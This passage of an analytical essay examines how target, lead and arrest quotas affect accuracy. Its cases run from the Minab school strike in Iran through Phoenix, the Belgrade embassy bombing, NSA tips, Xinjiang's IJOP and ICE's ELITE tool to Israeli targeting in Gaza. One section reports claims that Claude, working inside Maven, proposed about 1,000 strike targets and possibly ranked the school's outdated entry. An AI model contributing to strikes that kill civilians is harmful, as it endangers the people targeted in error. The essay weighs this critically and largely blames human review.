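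In principle, a force that needs 20 people where it once needed 2,000 can move some of the others to checking targets, but the Pentagon also cut the teams that check targets. The cuts shouldn't be attributed to a demand for more targets, because Hegseth had made "lethality" a priority well before the war, and the administration might have cut these teams even if it had planned to strike only ten sites. The cuts and the large opening assault both left less human attention for each target, and one strike isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

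Central Command says it takes the problem seriously. Cooper told Congress that the command was working to improve civilian protection, and in October it held a symposium on the subject with outside experts and some foreign allies.

### Would a smaller opening attack have spared the school?

Legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) doubts that speed or software is the main explanation. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, she groups Minab with earlier American errors. In 2015 a strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, and in August 2021 another strike there killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified them. Neither strike was part of a campaign that hit 1,000 targets in a day, so American forces can evidently make this kind of mistake at a slower pace too.

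Former officials made a similar argument to the news site Semafor, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). They blamed people who had overlooked clear signs that the building was a school. This is a good answer to the claim that an algorithm went wrong on its own, but a much weaker answer to the claim about volume, because a demand for many targets by a fixed date rushes people, and rushed people make more errors.

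Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had declined from neglect during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. If he is right, the command would have had too few skilled people in 2026 to check even a much smaller target list.

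It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the choice of this building. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which would be nearly the whole day's total. But the school's site was in the database long before Claude existed, so if Claude suggested it, it probably picked out or ranked an old entry. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the published reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Cooper says that AI helps his staff go through large amounts of information and that people make the final decisions.

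Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a more careful case against the system. It accepts that AI may not have created the bad intelligence but argues that AI brought it into decisions faster, on a larger scale and with fewer chances to check it. This fits the known sequence of events better than the idea that a machine picked a school. But it understates the commanders' role. If CNN's sources are right, people had the chance to check the entry, which had an alert attached, and chose not to.

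No source has reported that Central Command had to reach 1,000 targets or any other number. The reported order was for an overwhelming assault, and commanders needed their lists by the start of the war. That created pressure for volume, but not a quota. The difference may have mattered little to the analysts, because a large list with a fixed deadline leaves as few minutes for each target as a daily quota does.

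A smaller opening attack might well have hit the same building. A Revolutionary Guard naval base in the province beside the Strait of Hormuz would be a natural target in almost any war plan for Iran, and the old database entry would have been just as wrong in a plan with 100 targets. But staff would have had about ten times as long for each entry, and commanders would have had less reason to approve targets despite the alerts. The pressure for scale and speed probably didn't cause the original error, but it made people less likely to catch it. The case for this is reasonably good, though it rests on anonymous officials. The sources for CNN and Bloomberg both describe commanders or staff short of time before the first strikes, and the alerts were there to stop this kind of mistake.

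One school doesn't establish how accurate the rest of the list of 1,000 targets was. Nobody has published a check of the other 999, so no one should assume that the school was the only mistake and that the list was 99.9 percent precise. The most useful missing figure is the number of targets that commanders approved despite a warning about old intelligence. CNN's sources spoke of strikes in the plural. If there were five on the first day, the demand for scale explains little about the campaign as a whole, but if there were 300, there may have been other mistakes that outsiders didn't notice, because a missile that hits an abandoned barracks kills nobody and attracts no reporters.

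## What happened when earlier wars set target counts?

American officials were counting suspected enemies each month almost sixty years before the war in Iran. During the Vietnam War the Viet Cong, the communist movement fighting the South Vietnamese government, ran shadow governments in thousands of hamlets and towns. According to HistoryNet, Robert Komer, a former aide to President Lyndon Johnson, was in Vietnam in June 1967 to start a CIA-inspired plan to round up the network's leaders. The plan became known as the Phoenix Program. The CIA's *The Phung Hoang or Phoenix Program in Vietnam* explains that beneath the fighting between armies, each side was trying to organise the population, so the Viet Cong's organisers mattered as well as its battalions.

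Phoenix officials recorded a "neutralization" when a suspect was killed, captured or persuaded to defect. These outcomes provide very different evidence of whether the suspect was really a member. A defector has more or less admitted that he was, and a prisoner may still be able to show that he wasn't. Nobody can question a dead man, and he adds one to the total even if he was only a farmer.

Such mistakes were easy to make because a Viet Cong tax collector could look just like his neighbour. Most of the agents used aliases, carried real or forged government identity papers, and had nothing on them in public that tied them to the movement.

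### A monthly number of people

The goal most often cited for Phoenix is 1,800 neutralizations a month nationwide in 1969, reportedly set by the American managers of the pacification effort. That figure comes from later accounts, and an order or planning document would be better evidence. According to the CIA (1968), Allied and South Vietnamese combat units acting on their own accounted for 159 neutralizations in October 1968, or 11 percent of the month's total. That implies a total of about 1,450, so reaching 1,800 would have required an increase of roughly a quarter.

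The CIA presents the 159 as progress because it was more than these units had managed before and suggested that they had become more aware of the Viet Cong's political organisation. But patrols may also have mislabelled some of the dead. Combat units often learn who they have killed only afterwards, if at all, and a patrol has a reason to call a dead man an organiser once headquarters wants organisers killed. The excerpted figures don't show that any patrol did this, but false labels would also have raised the monthly total.

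The same report mentions obstruction and lack of cooperation by local officials, a real problem for a quota to solve. The CIA's *Comments on the 6 October 1969 Paper Entitled 'The Phoenix Program'* warns of local apathy and says that the government could not tolerate local accommodation with the enemy. A district chief who had quietly agreed to leave the Viet Cong alone would do nothing unless forced to, and a monthly quota was a simple way to force him. But he could meet it without going after the dangerous people, by choosing minor figures or men whose relatives were unlikely to take revenge.

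Citizendium's *Phoenix Program* says that the quotas bred corruption and encouraged people to denounce others to settle grudges. Wrongly detained people could spend a long time in jail before officials cleared them, and the jails were good places for actual Viet Cong to recruit. Citizendium is an online encyclopedia, so this is weak evidence for how often these abuses happened. The share of prisoners whom officials later cleared would have been a useful figure.

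Phoenix staff also kept computer files on suspects and neutralizations, reportedly from 1969. A computer could sort the entries by province and rank much faster than a clerk, but sorting did not correct entries that originated in an informer's grudge.

The managers reportedly tightened the counting rules in 1970, so that a captured suspect counted only after he was sentenced. The change was sensible because a district could otherwise detain a man, report him as a success and let him go. Its value still depended on the quality of the tribunals, and it didn't make the count of people killed more reliable, because they never had a hearing.

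*CIA's Phoenix Program Flies Again* (2009) reports that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reject Phoenix's reputation as an assassination programme and describe it as an intelligence operation with an "action arm" made up mostly of South Vietnamese. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* places the truth between the extremes, finding that Phoenix made positive contributions to the war effort but did the United States substantial political harm. These assessments defend the programme but do not show that its count was accurate. Phoenix could have badly damaged the Viet Cong even if many of the names in its totals were wrong, and Citizendium notes that the totals did not measure its effectiveness.

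### Trucks in Laos

Igloo White, an American operation in the same war, counted vehicles. Aircraft dropped acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. Staff at a computer centre in Thailand used the sensors' signals to work out where a convoy was heading, then sent aircraft to attack it.

The best-known numbers from this campaign are the air force's claims to have destroyed thousands of trucks. Officers added up these totals afterwards, and there may never have been a required number. But the totals were the main evidence that a very expensive system worked, which gave the people running it a reason to count generously.

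American intelligence agencies discounted the crews' claims of destroyed trucks. Their doubts are understandable, since a crew attacking at night may see a flash and not know whether the truck burned or drove away. Two crews may claim the same wreck, and mechanics may have a "destroyed" truck running again within a week.

Claims about destroyed trucks are easier to check than claims about people, because an analyst can check the total without seeing any of the strikes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an enemy begins the dry season with 6,000 trucks, imports 3,000 and ends it with 6,000. It has lost about 3,000 trucks from all causes, including breakdowns. If pilots claim to have destroyed 10,000, most of the claims are wrong or describe trucks that went back into service. The check depends on accurate estimates of imports and remaining trucks, but those estimates don't come from the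 pilots. A similar check on Phoenix would have needed reliable figures for how many members the Viet Cong had and how many it recruited each month, but that organisation was hidden, which was why Phoenix existed.

An outside agency can also be wrong. In a related dispute, CIA analysts argued for years with the American military command in Vietnam over how much ammunition reached communist forces through Cambodia, and the CIA eventually had to concede and revise its estimates.

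### Clark's search for targets

The 1999 war over Kosovo is much better documented. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March to stop its forces' attacks on ethnic Albanians in the province. Allied leaders hoped to win within days and started with a short list of targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wesley Clark's War* blames the short list on General Wesley Clark, the American who commanded NATO's forces. Planners had briefed him on at least 120 targets over the previous autumn and winter, but he submitted 51. Each proposal then took about two weeks to pass through American and NATO channels. Political leaders also held the list down. Some of them removed targets close to civilian buildings before the first night of bombing, and later they refused Clark's request to hit two ministries in Belgrade.

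President Slobodan Milosevic did not give in, and by the start of the second week NATO had only about 100 approved targets. Clark reportedly then set a goal of 2,000. Some planners are said to have objected that the number was arbitrary. If so, their objection was reasonable, because a round number was unlikely to match the number of places in Yugoslavia worth bombing, and nobody could explain why hitting 2,000 targets would change Milosevic's mind if hitting the first thousand had not.

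NATO never came near that total. John Hamre, then the deputy secretary of defense, told the House intelligence committee that NATO had attacked just over 900 targets (Hamre, 1999, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*). That is about 12 a day over 78 days, a small fraction of the American rate in Iran.

### How the CIA located the wrong building

On 7 May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The crew attacked the building they had orders to attack. The CIA had nominated that building as a target, and its director, George Tenet, explained to the same committee how it got onto the list in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999).

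The CIA meant to propose the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that bought equipment for the war. Bombing it required coordinates, so in mid-April an intelligence officer looked for its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, on three maps, but none showed the headquarters. He then estimated its position from the house numbers on parallel streets, using a land-navigation method that gives only an approximate location. The building he identified was the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

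Three CIA meetings reviewed the nomination, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file went forward with no caution about the location, and reviewers at the military's European command and the Joint Staff in Washington assumed it was right. They compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database, but an analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered the same wrong location there, so the check could not reveal the mistake.

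Staff also looked for embassies, hospitals and schools nearby. Every database they used still listed the Chinese embassy at its old address, about four miles away, although it had moved in 1996 and American officials had visited the new building. Tenet explained that the databases were built "to catalog targets not non-targets". In 2021, the Israeli army similarly kept examples of targets but no record of what its analysts had rejected.

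One officer nearly stopped the strike. He had no role in targeting, but he heard about the nomination by chance and remembered that the headquarters was a block away. On 4 May he called an officer in Naples about the discrepancy, and that evening he found information that supported his doubt. He left for training before he could pass it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list, and by the time he reached Naples by phone, the aircraft was on its way. The people who took the call say they understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target belonging to the same agency. The committee found that the accounts of these calls were inconsistent and attributed the failure to miscommunication.

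### Did the demand for targets cause the mistake?

Congresswoman Heather Wilson observed that people under time pressure often don't check their work, and asked the witnesses whether there had been repeated requests for more targets. Hamre answered "Yes". The war had gone on longer than Washington expected, and the military was looking for more ways to put pressure on Milosevic. Tenet had already said that some time in March the command told the CIA it was looking for targets.

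The two officials best placed to know have therefore confirmed the demand on the record. But neither of them mentioned a goal of 2,000 or said that the demand caused the error. Any link between Clark's reported number and the embassy is conjecture. A direct link is harder to believe because the CIA had begun to consider the procurement headquarters in March, when the war had barely started.

The CIA had weeks to prepare one target and held three meetings about it, so haste is not a very good explanation either. More time in those meetings would have helped only if somebody had used it to ask about the map.

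The demand for targets more plausibly caused harm by bringing in an inexperienced office. Tenet said that the CIA did not normally assemble complete target files by itself, that this was the only target it nominated in the war, and that it had no written procedure for doing so. *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, a summary of the newspaper's April 2000 inquiry by the media-watch group FAIR, says that the nomination came from a small CIA office concerned with the spread of missiles and nuclear weapons, which had no experience of targeting or of the Balkans. It says the office acted on its own initiative, apparently without a request from NATO or the Pentagon.

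That last point fits poorly with Tenet's account that the command had asked for targets. Both may be true if the command asked for targets in general but nobody asked this office for this one. The Israeli officer who added 1,200 names because attacks had slowed also acted without an order. People who hear that headquarters is short of targets can respond without waiting for a quota. That the CIA office did so is an inference, since no one from it has publicly explained why it made the nomination.

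The target may also have been less important than officials claimed. Hamre told the committee that destroying the headquarters would shorten the war, but according to FAIR nobody ever bombed it. That is what one would expect if the headquarters had been a marginal addition to the list, though there could be other reasons, including a wish to keep bombs away from the embassy's neighbourhood after the disaster there.

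The New York Times found no evidence for unnamed NATO officers' claim to European newspapers that the United States bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav military radio signals. The record of mundane, specific mistakes is also more convincing than a plot that would have needed all of them as cover. If the officers were right, though, the case has no bearing on target counts.

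### One error in 900

Hamre asked himself whether it was too easy to put a target on the list. He concluded that it was not, because the procurement headquarters was a proper target and reviewers had asked the right questions about it. But a file with the wrong building in it passed every review. In answer to his next question, he admitted that the system for locating targets had failed and needed to change.

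He also said that the system had worked for 99.9 percent of targets, since the embassy was the only one of about 900 that staff had misidentified while preparing the file. This good record counts against the idea that searching for more targets must ruin a list. But it is an average over the whole list, and most of those targets came from people whose job was targeting. The CIA had nominated only one target alone, and it was the misidentified embassy. One case is far too few to calculate marginal precision, but it is a reason to check nominations from a new source separately.

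The 99.9 percent covers only one type of error. Hamre counted 30 cases of unintended damage. In ten, the weapon hit the right target but also killed civilians, as when a train reached a railway bridge just before the bomb. Three more resulted from human error in identifying the target and two from faulty equipment, while investigators had not yet found the cause of 14. The remaining case was the embassy. At the hearing he compared the 30 cases with 9,300 strike sorties, which gives a rate of about 0.3 percent. As a share of 900 targets, the rate is about 3 percent.

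Tenet's remarks on the databases fit the economic argument about measured and unmeasured tasks. Someone should have entered the embassy's new address in 1996, but doing so would not have added to anyone's target total. Tenet said that people saw database work as "low visibility, unrewarding, and unappreciated", and that it was often the first thing cut when resources were tight. He blamed years of diverting staff to current operations, most recently to meet the demand for targets in Kosovo.

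### Who could check the total

| | Phoenix | Igloo White | Kosovo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials counted | People killed, captured or persuaded to defect | Trucks claimed as destroyed | Targets on the list |
| Number demanded | 1,800 a month (commonly cited) | None established | 2,000 (reported) |
| Check from outside the unit | Sentencing, for prisoners only | Estimates by intelligence agencies | Military review, using the same faulty data |

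The Kosovo nomination went through the most reviews, but they were of little use because the reviewers all relied on the same record. The agencies that doubted the truck claims had less contact with the strikes but had their own information. Phoenix had an outside check on prisoners, but it came after the arrest, sometimes long after.

Several people in the CIA and the Pentagon knew where the embassy was, and asking them would have saved it, but nobody did. Tenet told the committee that in future, officials who knew a city would have to review and sign each target file. Hamre agreed, but said it would be much harder to look at every target in a war the size of the 1991 Gulf War, when American forces had processed 2,000 strikes a night.

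## What happens when security agencies count leads?

A wrong lead usually does less harm than a wrong strike, so a security agency can reasonably accept far lower precision than an air force can. In the years after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, sent the FBI a very large number of leads. The FBI later checked a sample and found that about one in 83 of those leads had produced a significant result.

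### Calls to Pizza Hut

The leads came from Stellar Wind, a secret programme that President George W. Bush authorised in October 2001 and that operated without the usual warrants. Analysts started with a phone number that a suspect used abroad, found the American numbers called from it, and then found the numbers called from those, according to the New York Times' *Spy Agency Data After Sept. 11 Led F.B.I. to Dead Ends* (2006). The Justice Department's inspector general wrote in a volume of the *StellarWind IG Report* (2009) that most of the leads concerned phone numbers and e-mail addresses at best one or two steps from those of suspected terrorists.

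If every phone is in contact with 50 others, one suspect's phone leads to 50 phones at the first step and up to 2,500 at the second. Nearly all of them will belong to relatives, shops and dentists. FBI agents joked that a new batch of tips meant more "calls to Pizza Hut".

Even a direct call from a suspicious number could be innocent. In Seattle, several interviews revealed that the callers were relatives abroad who had no phone at home, so they called from local stores that sold prepaid calls. A terrorist might have used the same phone without having any connection to them.

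FBI headquarters sent unfamiliar or urgent telephone numbers to its field offices as "Action" leads, which agents had to look into. From October 2003, agents did this through a "threat assessment", in which they searched government and commercial databases, identified the subscriber and sometimes interviewed him. None of the agents the inspector general's staff asked could recall opening an investigation as a result.

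The pressure for volume in this case came from a duty to check every lead. FBI director Robert Mueller told the inspector general that his philosophy after the attacks was that "no lead goes unaddressed". A field supervisor complained that headquarters had turned the local offices into "insurance carriers", responsible for every lead but without the details needed to judge which were urgent. A former prosecutor told the New York Times that a trained investigator would never have pursued these leads, "but after 9/11, you had to". Officials can expect blame if they ignore a lead that later proves important, but they are unlikely to be punished for checking a thousand useless ones.

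For the first three years, the agencies could easily count the tips but could not reliably count the good ones, because FBI headquarters did not require field offices to report results until October 2004. The NSA wanted to know how its tips had turned out, and an FBI unit chief recalled that it was uncomfortable when the field offices' only answer was, in effect, "You're sending us garbage."

### One significant lead in 83

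In January 2006, about 30 FBI analysts spent a week tracing what had happened to a random sample of tips from 2001 to 2005. They counted a tip as significant if it led to identifying a terrorist, deporting a suspected terrorist, or recruiting an informant who could report on terrorists. By this test, 1.2 percent were significant.

The figure is imprecise, partly because the analysts counted tips with no known outcome as not significant. Headquarters had filtered out 28 percent of the sampled tips without sending them to a field office, and field offices had reported no result for another 22 percent. Among the remaining tips, the rate was about 2.4 percent. The study also generally left out the value of leads that field offices could use at their own discretion, some of which had helped with existing cases. However, several of the "significant" tips concerned people the FBI was already investigating.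 In a second study, of e-mail addresses that the NSA had sent between August 2004 and January 2006, the analysts found no significant tips, although some investigations were still open.

Even 1.2 percent is surely far better than agents would achieve by calling Americans at random. Whether it was good enough depends on how long each check took and what else the agents could have done with the time. If a check took ten hours, one significant result would take about 830 hours, or roughly five months of one agent's work. That is a small amount of time for stopping a bombing, but rather a lot for finding an informant with little to report.

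Mueller argued that a low "percentage of hits" was no reason to write off a programme. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, told the New York Times that the reply to complaints about so much work for so little information was, "Have you got anything better?" Some officials who spoke to the newspaper thought the tips had taken agents away from more productive counterterrorism work.

Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when the programme began, argued that the dead ends were also useful because they helped to establish that fewer terrorists were hiding in the country than officials had feared. This is a good argument only if the search would have found any terrorists who were there. Even a thousand dead ends would not be evidence against the existence of a cell that never contacted a number the NSA was watching.

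Officials agreed that the programme played a role in the arrest of two men in Albany in 2004, but disagreed about its role in two better-known cases, a plot to set off fertiliser bombs in London and a plan to bring down the Brooklyn Bridge with a blowtorch. An FBI document from 2007 claims that success should also include plots that never formed because investigations had disrupted them, but nobody can count those.

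The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the information had value in some cases but generally played a limited role. The Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program* (2009) says that many FBI witnesses believed the mere possibility of a useful result made the leads worth checking. The CIA, which also received information from the programme, had no procedure for assessing whether it was useful.

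These judgements cover the whole programme, but most of the agents' complaints were about its weakest tips. The NSA eventually responded by ranking its tips from 1 to 3, with 3 the most urgent. If nearly all the significant results came from the 3s, the FBI could have stopped following up the 1s at little risk, and a success rate for each rank would have been more useful to Mueller than the overall figure.

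Closing a lead also didn't undo all the harm. Agents recorded where people lived and worked, where they had travelled and who their relatives were. The FBI kept this information in its databases even after agents decided the people had no link to terrorism. The inspector general recommended that the Justice Department track how much of it the FBI was keeping.

### A third of the drafts cancelled

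Fusion centres are offices, partly funded by federal grants, where American state and local police share intelligence with the federal government. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posts intelligence officers there who send draft reports to headquarters for wider distribution. A Senate subcommittee examined the drafts these officers filed between April 2009 and April 2010.

The officers filed 610 drafts, 574 of them unclassified, according to the subcommittee's report, as quoted in emptywheel's *The Senate Report on Fusion Center Fails to Ask or Answer* (2012). Reviewers at headquarters cancelled 188 of the unclassified drafts, nearly a third. DHS kept a record of its rejections, which the Israeli army had not done before 2021.

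A cancelled draft could be accurate and still not be a lead, because a lead also has to be relevant. Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers* gives the example of a fusion centre that wrote up a Muslim community group's list of recommended books. Other centres reported on American citizens who spoke at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting. Someone who needs something to file can always find accurate information, whether or not it is relevant.

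The state totals alone can't show whether superiors assessed these officers by the number of reports they filed. Texas, California and Arizona produced 416 of the 574 unclassified drafts, or 72 percent, while the centres in 19 states produced none. Managers who rewarded officers for filing more reports could have caused this difference, but all three states border Mexico and may have had more smuggling to report.

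A Senate subcommittee that examined anti-terror data centres "could identify nothing that uncovered a terrorist threat", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012). But Department of Homeland Security officials had credited the centres with helping to uncover a plot to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The department called the Senate report outdated, inaccurate and too focused on the information the centres produced, and said it ignored how local governments benefited from working with federal intelligence officials.

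DHS was therefore arguing that the subcommittee had counted the wrong thing. The argument is partly fair, because an officer who answers a local detective's question on the phone may do more good than one who files ten reports. But the department would then need another way to tell whether the centres worked, and it wasn't even sure what they had cost. Estimates of federal spending ranged from under $300 million to $1.4 billion.

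### One week in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, a region of western China with a large Muslim population, officials could confine a person because of a lead. The police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about residents and flags people as suspicious. In November 2019, journalists published some of the platform's confidential bulletins in the China Cables, a set of leaked government papers.

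China Cables' *IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019) covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. The platform sent local governments the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons" that week. After what the bulletin calls verification and handling, officials had put 706 of them in criminal detention and sent 15,683 to "education and training".

| Prefecture | Flagged | Criminally detained | Sent to "education and training" | Share of flagged sent |
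|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | None listed | 11,165 | 68% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 542 | 2,475 | 75% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 85 | 737 | 28% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 79 | About 1,306 (by subtraction) | 55% |

(The prefectures' flagged totals add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the bulletin's own total, so there is a slip somewhere in the document or its translation.)

Officials confined two-thirds of the flagged people. These confinements reflect only what officials decided to do, and they did not have to prove a crime to send someone for "training." They placed about 3 percent of the flagged people in criminal detention, which at least implies a specific accusation. An official who counted every confinement as a success might still conclude that the platform's leads were very precise, certainly compared with the NSA's.

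The differences between prefectures also suggest that local officials mattered a lot. Hotan sent three-quarters of its flagged people to training and Kizilsu just over a quarter, although the same platform had flagged them in the same week. Kashgar had two-thirds of all the names and apparently no criminal detentions. The platform may have sent Kizilsu weaker leads, but it is at least as likely that officials in different prefectures had different ideas about what to do with the people it flagged.

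Some of the leads were very weak. China Cables' *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019), dated 21 June 2017, lists 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account at least three times in less than two years. That could include people who kept switching to a cheaper deal. Zhu Hailun, then the region's top security official, told staff in a handwritten note on the bulletin to send it quickly to local party secretaries so that they could arrange examinations.

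The weekly bulletin contains some evidence of volume pressure. It reports advice from an official's inspection in Kizilsu that the region should "actively and quantitatively push data to the prefectures" and follow up on the results. This is a demand for more leads and for a record of what became of them, but it doesn't set a number of people to detain. Some reports have described detention quotas for individual villages, and an order containing such a quota would be much stronger evidence than the bulletin's advice.

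Beijing has described the centres as vocational schools that taught job skills and prevented extremism, and Chinese officials have dismissed the leaked papers as fabricated. If the papers are genuine, it is hard to believe the centres were ordinary schools, because the people sent there were chosen from a list of suspects, and the bulletin counts them alongside those in criminal detention.

### Eight arrests a day in Oregon

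Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, has said publicly that the administration's target was 3,000 immigration arrests a day. That is about 1.1 million a year. DHS, which oversees Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), has denied that its officers have arrest quotas.

In December 2025 an ICE officer identified only as JB testified in a lawsuit over arrests in Oregon that his team of nine to 12 officers had been told orally to aim for eight arrests a day, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Agents Bare Surveillance Tech Use in Deportation Frenzy*. Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony* reports that the government's lawyer objected when the plaintiffs' lawyer called this a quota, and that the judge overruled the objection.

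JB's testimony is better evidence of a numerical quota than anything that has emerged about Israeli targeting, because he was a serving officer who testified in court about his own team. It also shows that the absence of a written order proves little about whether a quota existed.

Whether the goal was strictly a quota depends on what happened to a team that missed it. DHS's denial could be literally true if the department means that it has no formal quota with penalties. Accounts differ on whether JB said he met the target. International Business Times UK reports that he confirmed meeting it, while Briefly's *ICE used arrest quotas and surveillance technology in Oregon immigration raids* quotes him as saying, "I made as many arrests as I could, as long as it was lawful." The quotation is safer to rely on, but it leaves open whether he reached eight.

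The link between JB's team goal of eight arrests a day and Miller's 3,000 is also an inference. Innovation Law Lab, whose lawyer questioned JB, estimated that team goals like his would add up to about 50 arrests a day across Oregon. That would take about six such teams, but JB described only his own.

### What the map can tell an officer

JB's testimony also appears to be the first time ICE disclosed in court that it uses ELITE. Palantir, the company behind the Pentagon's Maven system, makes the tool for ICE. It shows potential deportation targets on a map, opens a dossier on each person, and gives a "confidence score" for their current address, according to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*. Fortune's *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026) adds that the data comes partly from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Neither Palantir nor DHS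 answered Fortune's questions about how ICE uses the tool.

The score estimates whether a particular person lives at an address. It does not measure whether that person is deportable, and an officer can't use it to confirm that the man walking out of the door is the one in the dossier. A high score is therefore much more useful to an officer looking for a named person than to one looking for anybody.

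ELITE can help with both kinds of search. Its functions include a heat map and exportable target lists, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of a leaked user guide. JB compared the tool to Google Maps and said it shows the estimated concentration of people with some immigration history.

Suppose that 30 of the 100 adults in an apartment complex are deportable. The complex would stand out on a heat map, and a team that needed eight arrests would have good reason to wait outside. But if the officers stopped people as they left for work, seven in ten would be citizens or lawful residents. Most of the stops would be mistakes even if the map's data were accurate, because the officers would have treated a lead about a place as a lead about everyone in it.

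The judge in Oregon similarly doubted that ELITE's leads were reliably accurate and thought the system could sweep in people who were lawfully present, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. Much of the testimony concerned an operation on 30 October 2025 in Woodburn, a largely Latino city with many farm workers, where officers took at least 31 people in one day.

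### Did the goal change who was arrested?

According to American Community Media's *ICE's New Data Weapon Threatens Surge in Warrantless Arrests*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calculated from leaked DHS data that 73 percent of people in ICE detention had no criminal conviction and 5 percent had a conviction for a violent crime. Critics of the arrest goal often cite such figures as proof that officers were arresting the wrong people.

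The 73 percent is not an error rate, because a person can be deportable without having committed a crime. Measuring precision would require the share of those arrested who turned out to be citizens or to have a right to stay. The figures also describe only one moment, in the autumn of 2025. Without the same percentages from before the goal was set, they can't show how much had changed, let alone why.

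A goal like JB's is likely to change who gets arrested. To make eight arrests a day, nine to 12 officers can spend at most 1.1 to 1.5 officer-days on each arrest, on average. If four officers watch a house for two days to catch one man with an assault conviction, they use eight officer-days and add one arrest to the count. In the same time, officers outside an apartment complex could make several. Eckhouse found that American police forces that adopted arrest statistics as a management tool made more minor arrests.

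But an administration that wanted to deport everyone it legally could would also arrest more people without convictions, even if it never mentioned a number. American Community Media reports that the administration aims for one million deportations a year, which is both a priority and a count. If officials had kept the target of 3,000 but allowed officers to arrest only people with convictions, teams might have missed the target rather than lowered their standards. The wider priorities let officers pursue the target by arresting people without a record, and the target gave them a reason to do it quickly.

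The software is a weaker explanation for the change in who was arrested. ELITE makes people easier to find, but in principle officers could use such a map to look only for people with serious convictions. American Community Media reports that 80 percent of ICE detentions in Oregon were warrantless arrests of people without a criminal record, made in the community rather than in jails, and says it is no coincidence that tools like ELITE are useful there. It also mentions that state law bars Oregon's police from cooperating with ICE. That law could produce much the same pattern without the software, because officers who can't collect people from local jails have to look for them in streets and car parks, where fewer people have a record.

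A much better test would compare ICE teams that had the same software and the same instructions on whom to arrest, but different daily goals. If the teams with higher goals arrested more people whom they later had to release, the higher goals would be the most likely cause. ICE could probably make this comparison from its own arrest records, but it would have to ask supervisors what goals they had given their teams, since at least one was never written down.

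The judge broadly halted warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon, according to Que Onda Magazine's *ICE Surveillance App and Arrest Targets Revealed in Oregon Lawsuit*. He did not need to settle the question to do so. By mid-December 2025, the operation that JB's team belonged to had already made more than 1,200 arrests in the Portland area.

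## Was it the count, or the orders behind it?

Several Israeli officers blamed hurried checks and weak evidence on a demand for targets, but an army can lower its standards for other reasons. Its leaders may have wanted heavier bombing, in which case the rising count only reflected their decision. The software may have produced so many names that commanders came to expect more. Or the army may have needed a long list because it was fighting a large enemy. If the leaders' orders were the cause, an army that stopped counting targets would behave much as before.

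### A number to propose each day

The best evidence for the count comes from a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), which drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Eleven officers and officials said the air force used up much of its target bank within days, which put intelligence officers under intense pressure to find new targets. Five officers said many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day.

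This is the closest thing to a quota in the testimony about Gaza, and it has much broader support than the accounts a few sources had given +972 of such pressure. But the newspaper does not report the number, who set it, or what happened to an officer who missed it.

The case for blaming the count is that it explains why some units checked so much less than others. Several elite units had time to look for a few senior leaders, whereas most intelligence units, especially in the infantry divisions preparing to invade, had very little time to build a much longer list of junior fighters. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, it was enough that Lavender listed him. The army denies that this was its policy and says superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender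 alone.

If the units with daily numbers were also the ones that accepted a Lavender listing as proof, this would be strong evidence that the count changed behaviour, but Kingsley does not connect the two. Units looking for senior leaders would also have taken more time over each one even if superiors judged every unit the same way.

Anger is another possible cause. A dozen officers recalled that some colleagues became less strict about procedure after the Hamas attack. Five senior officers independently described the mood as "harbu darbu", a Hebrew expression for attacking without restraint. An officer in that mood might skip a check even if nobody was counting his targets.

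### The orders of October 2023

The argument that the leaders' orders mattered more than the count rests mostly on when the orders were given. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, while Israeli soldiers were still fighting Hamas inside Israel, the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit on how many civilians they could put at risk had rarely reached ten. The new definition of a target also covered lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds.

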